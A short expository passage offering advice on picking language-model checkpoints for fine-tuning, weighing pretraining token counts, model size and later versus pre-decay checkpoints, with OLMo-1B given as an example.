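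A model's pretraining token count is, by itself, a poor guide to how well it will perform after fine-tuning. Ten trillion tokens of general web text may prepare a model for mathematics less well than a much shorter run that includes plenty of mathematics. If the user can afford to run it, a larger model trained on the same text will usually perform better after fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning improves it no more than it improves a smaller one.

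The later of two checkpoints of the same model is the sensible default for fine-tuning. Its advantage may be small, and a low learning rate or some replay of general text can limit forgetting. If the developers have also published checkpoints from before the learning rate decayed, those are worth testing too, especially for a small model with more than about 2,000 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B is the only model in that range whose fine-tuned scores anyone has followed closely, and its later checkpoint did worse.
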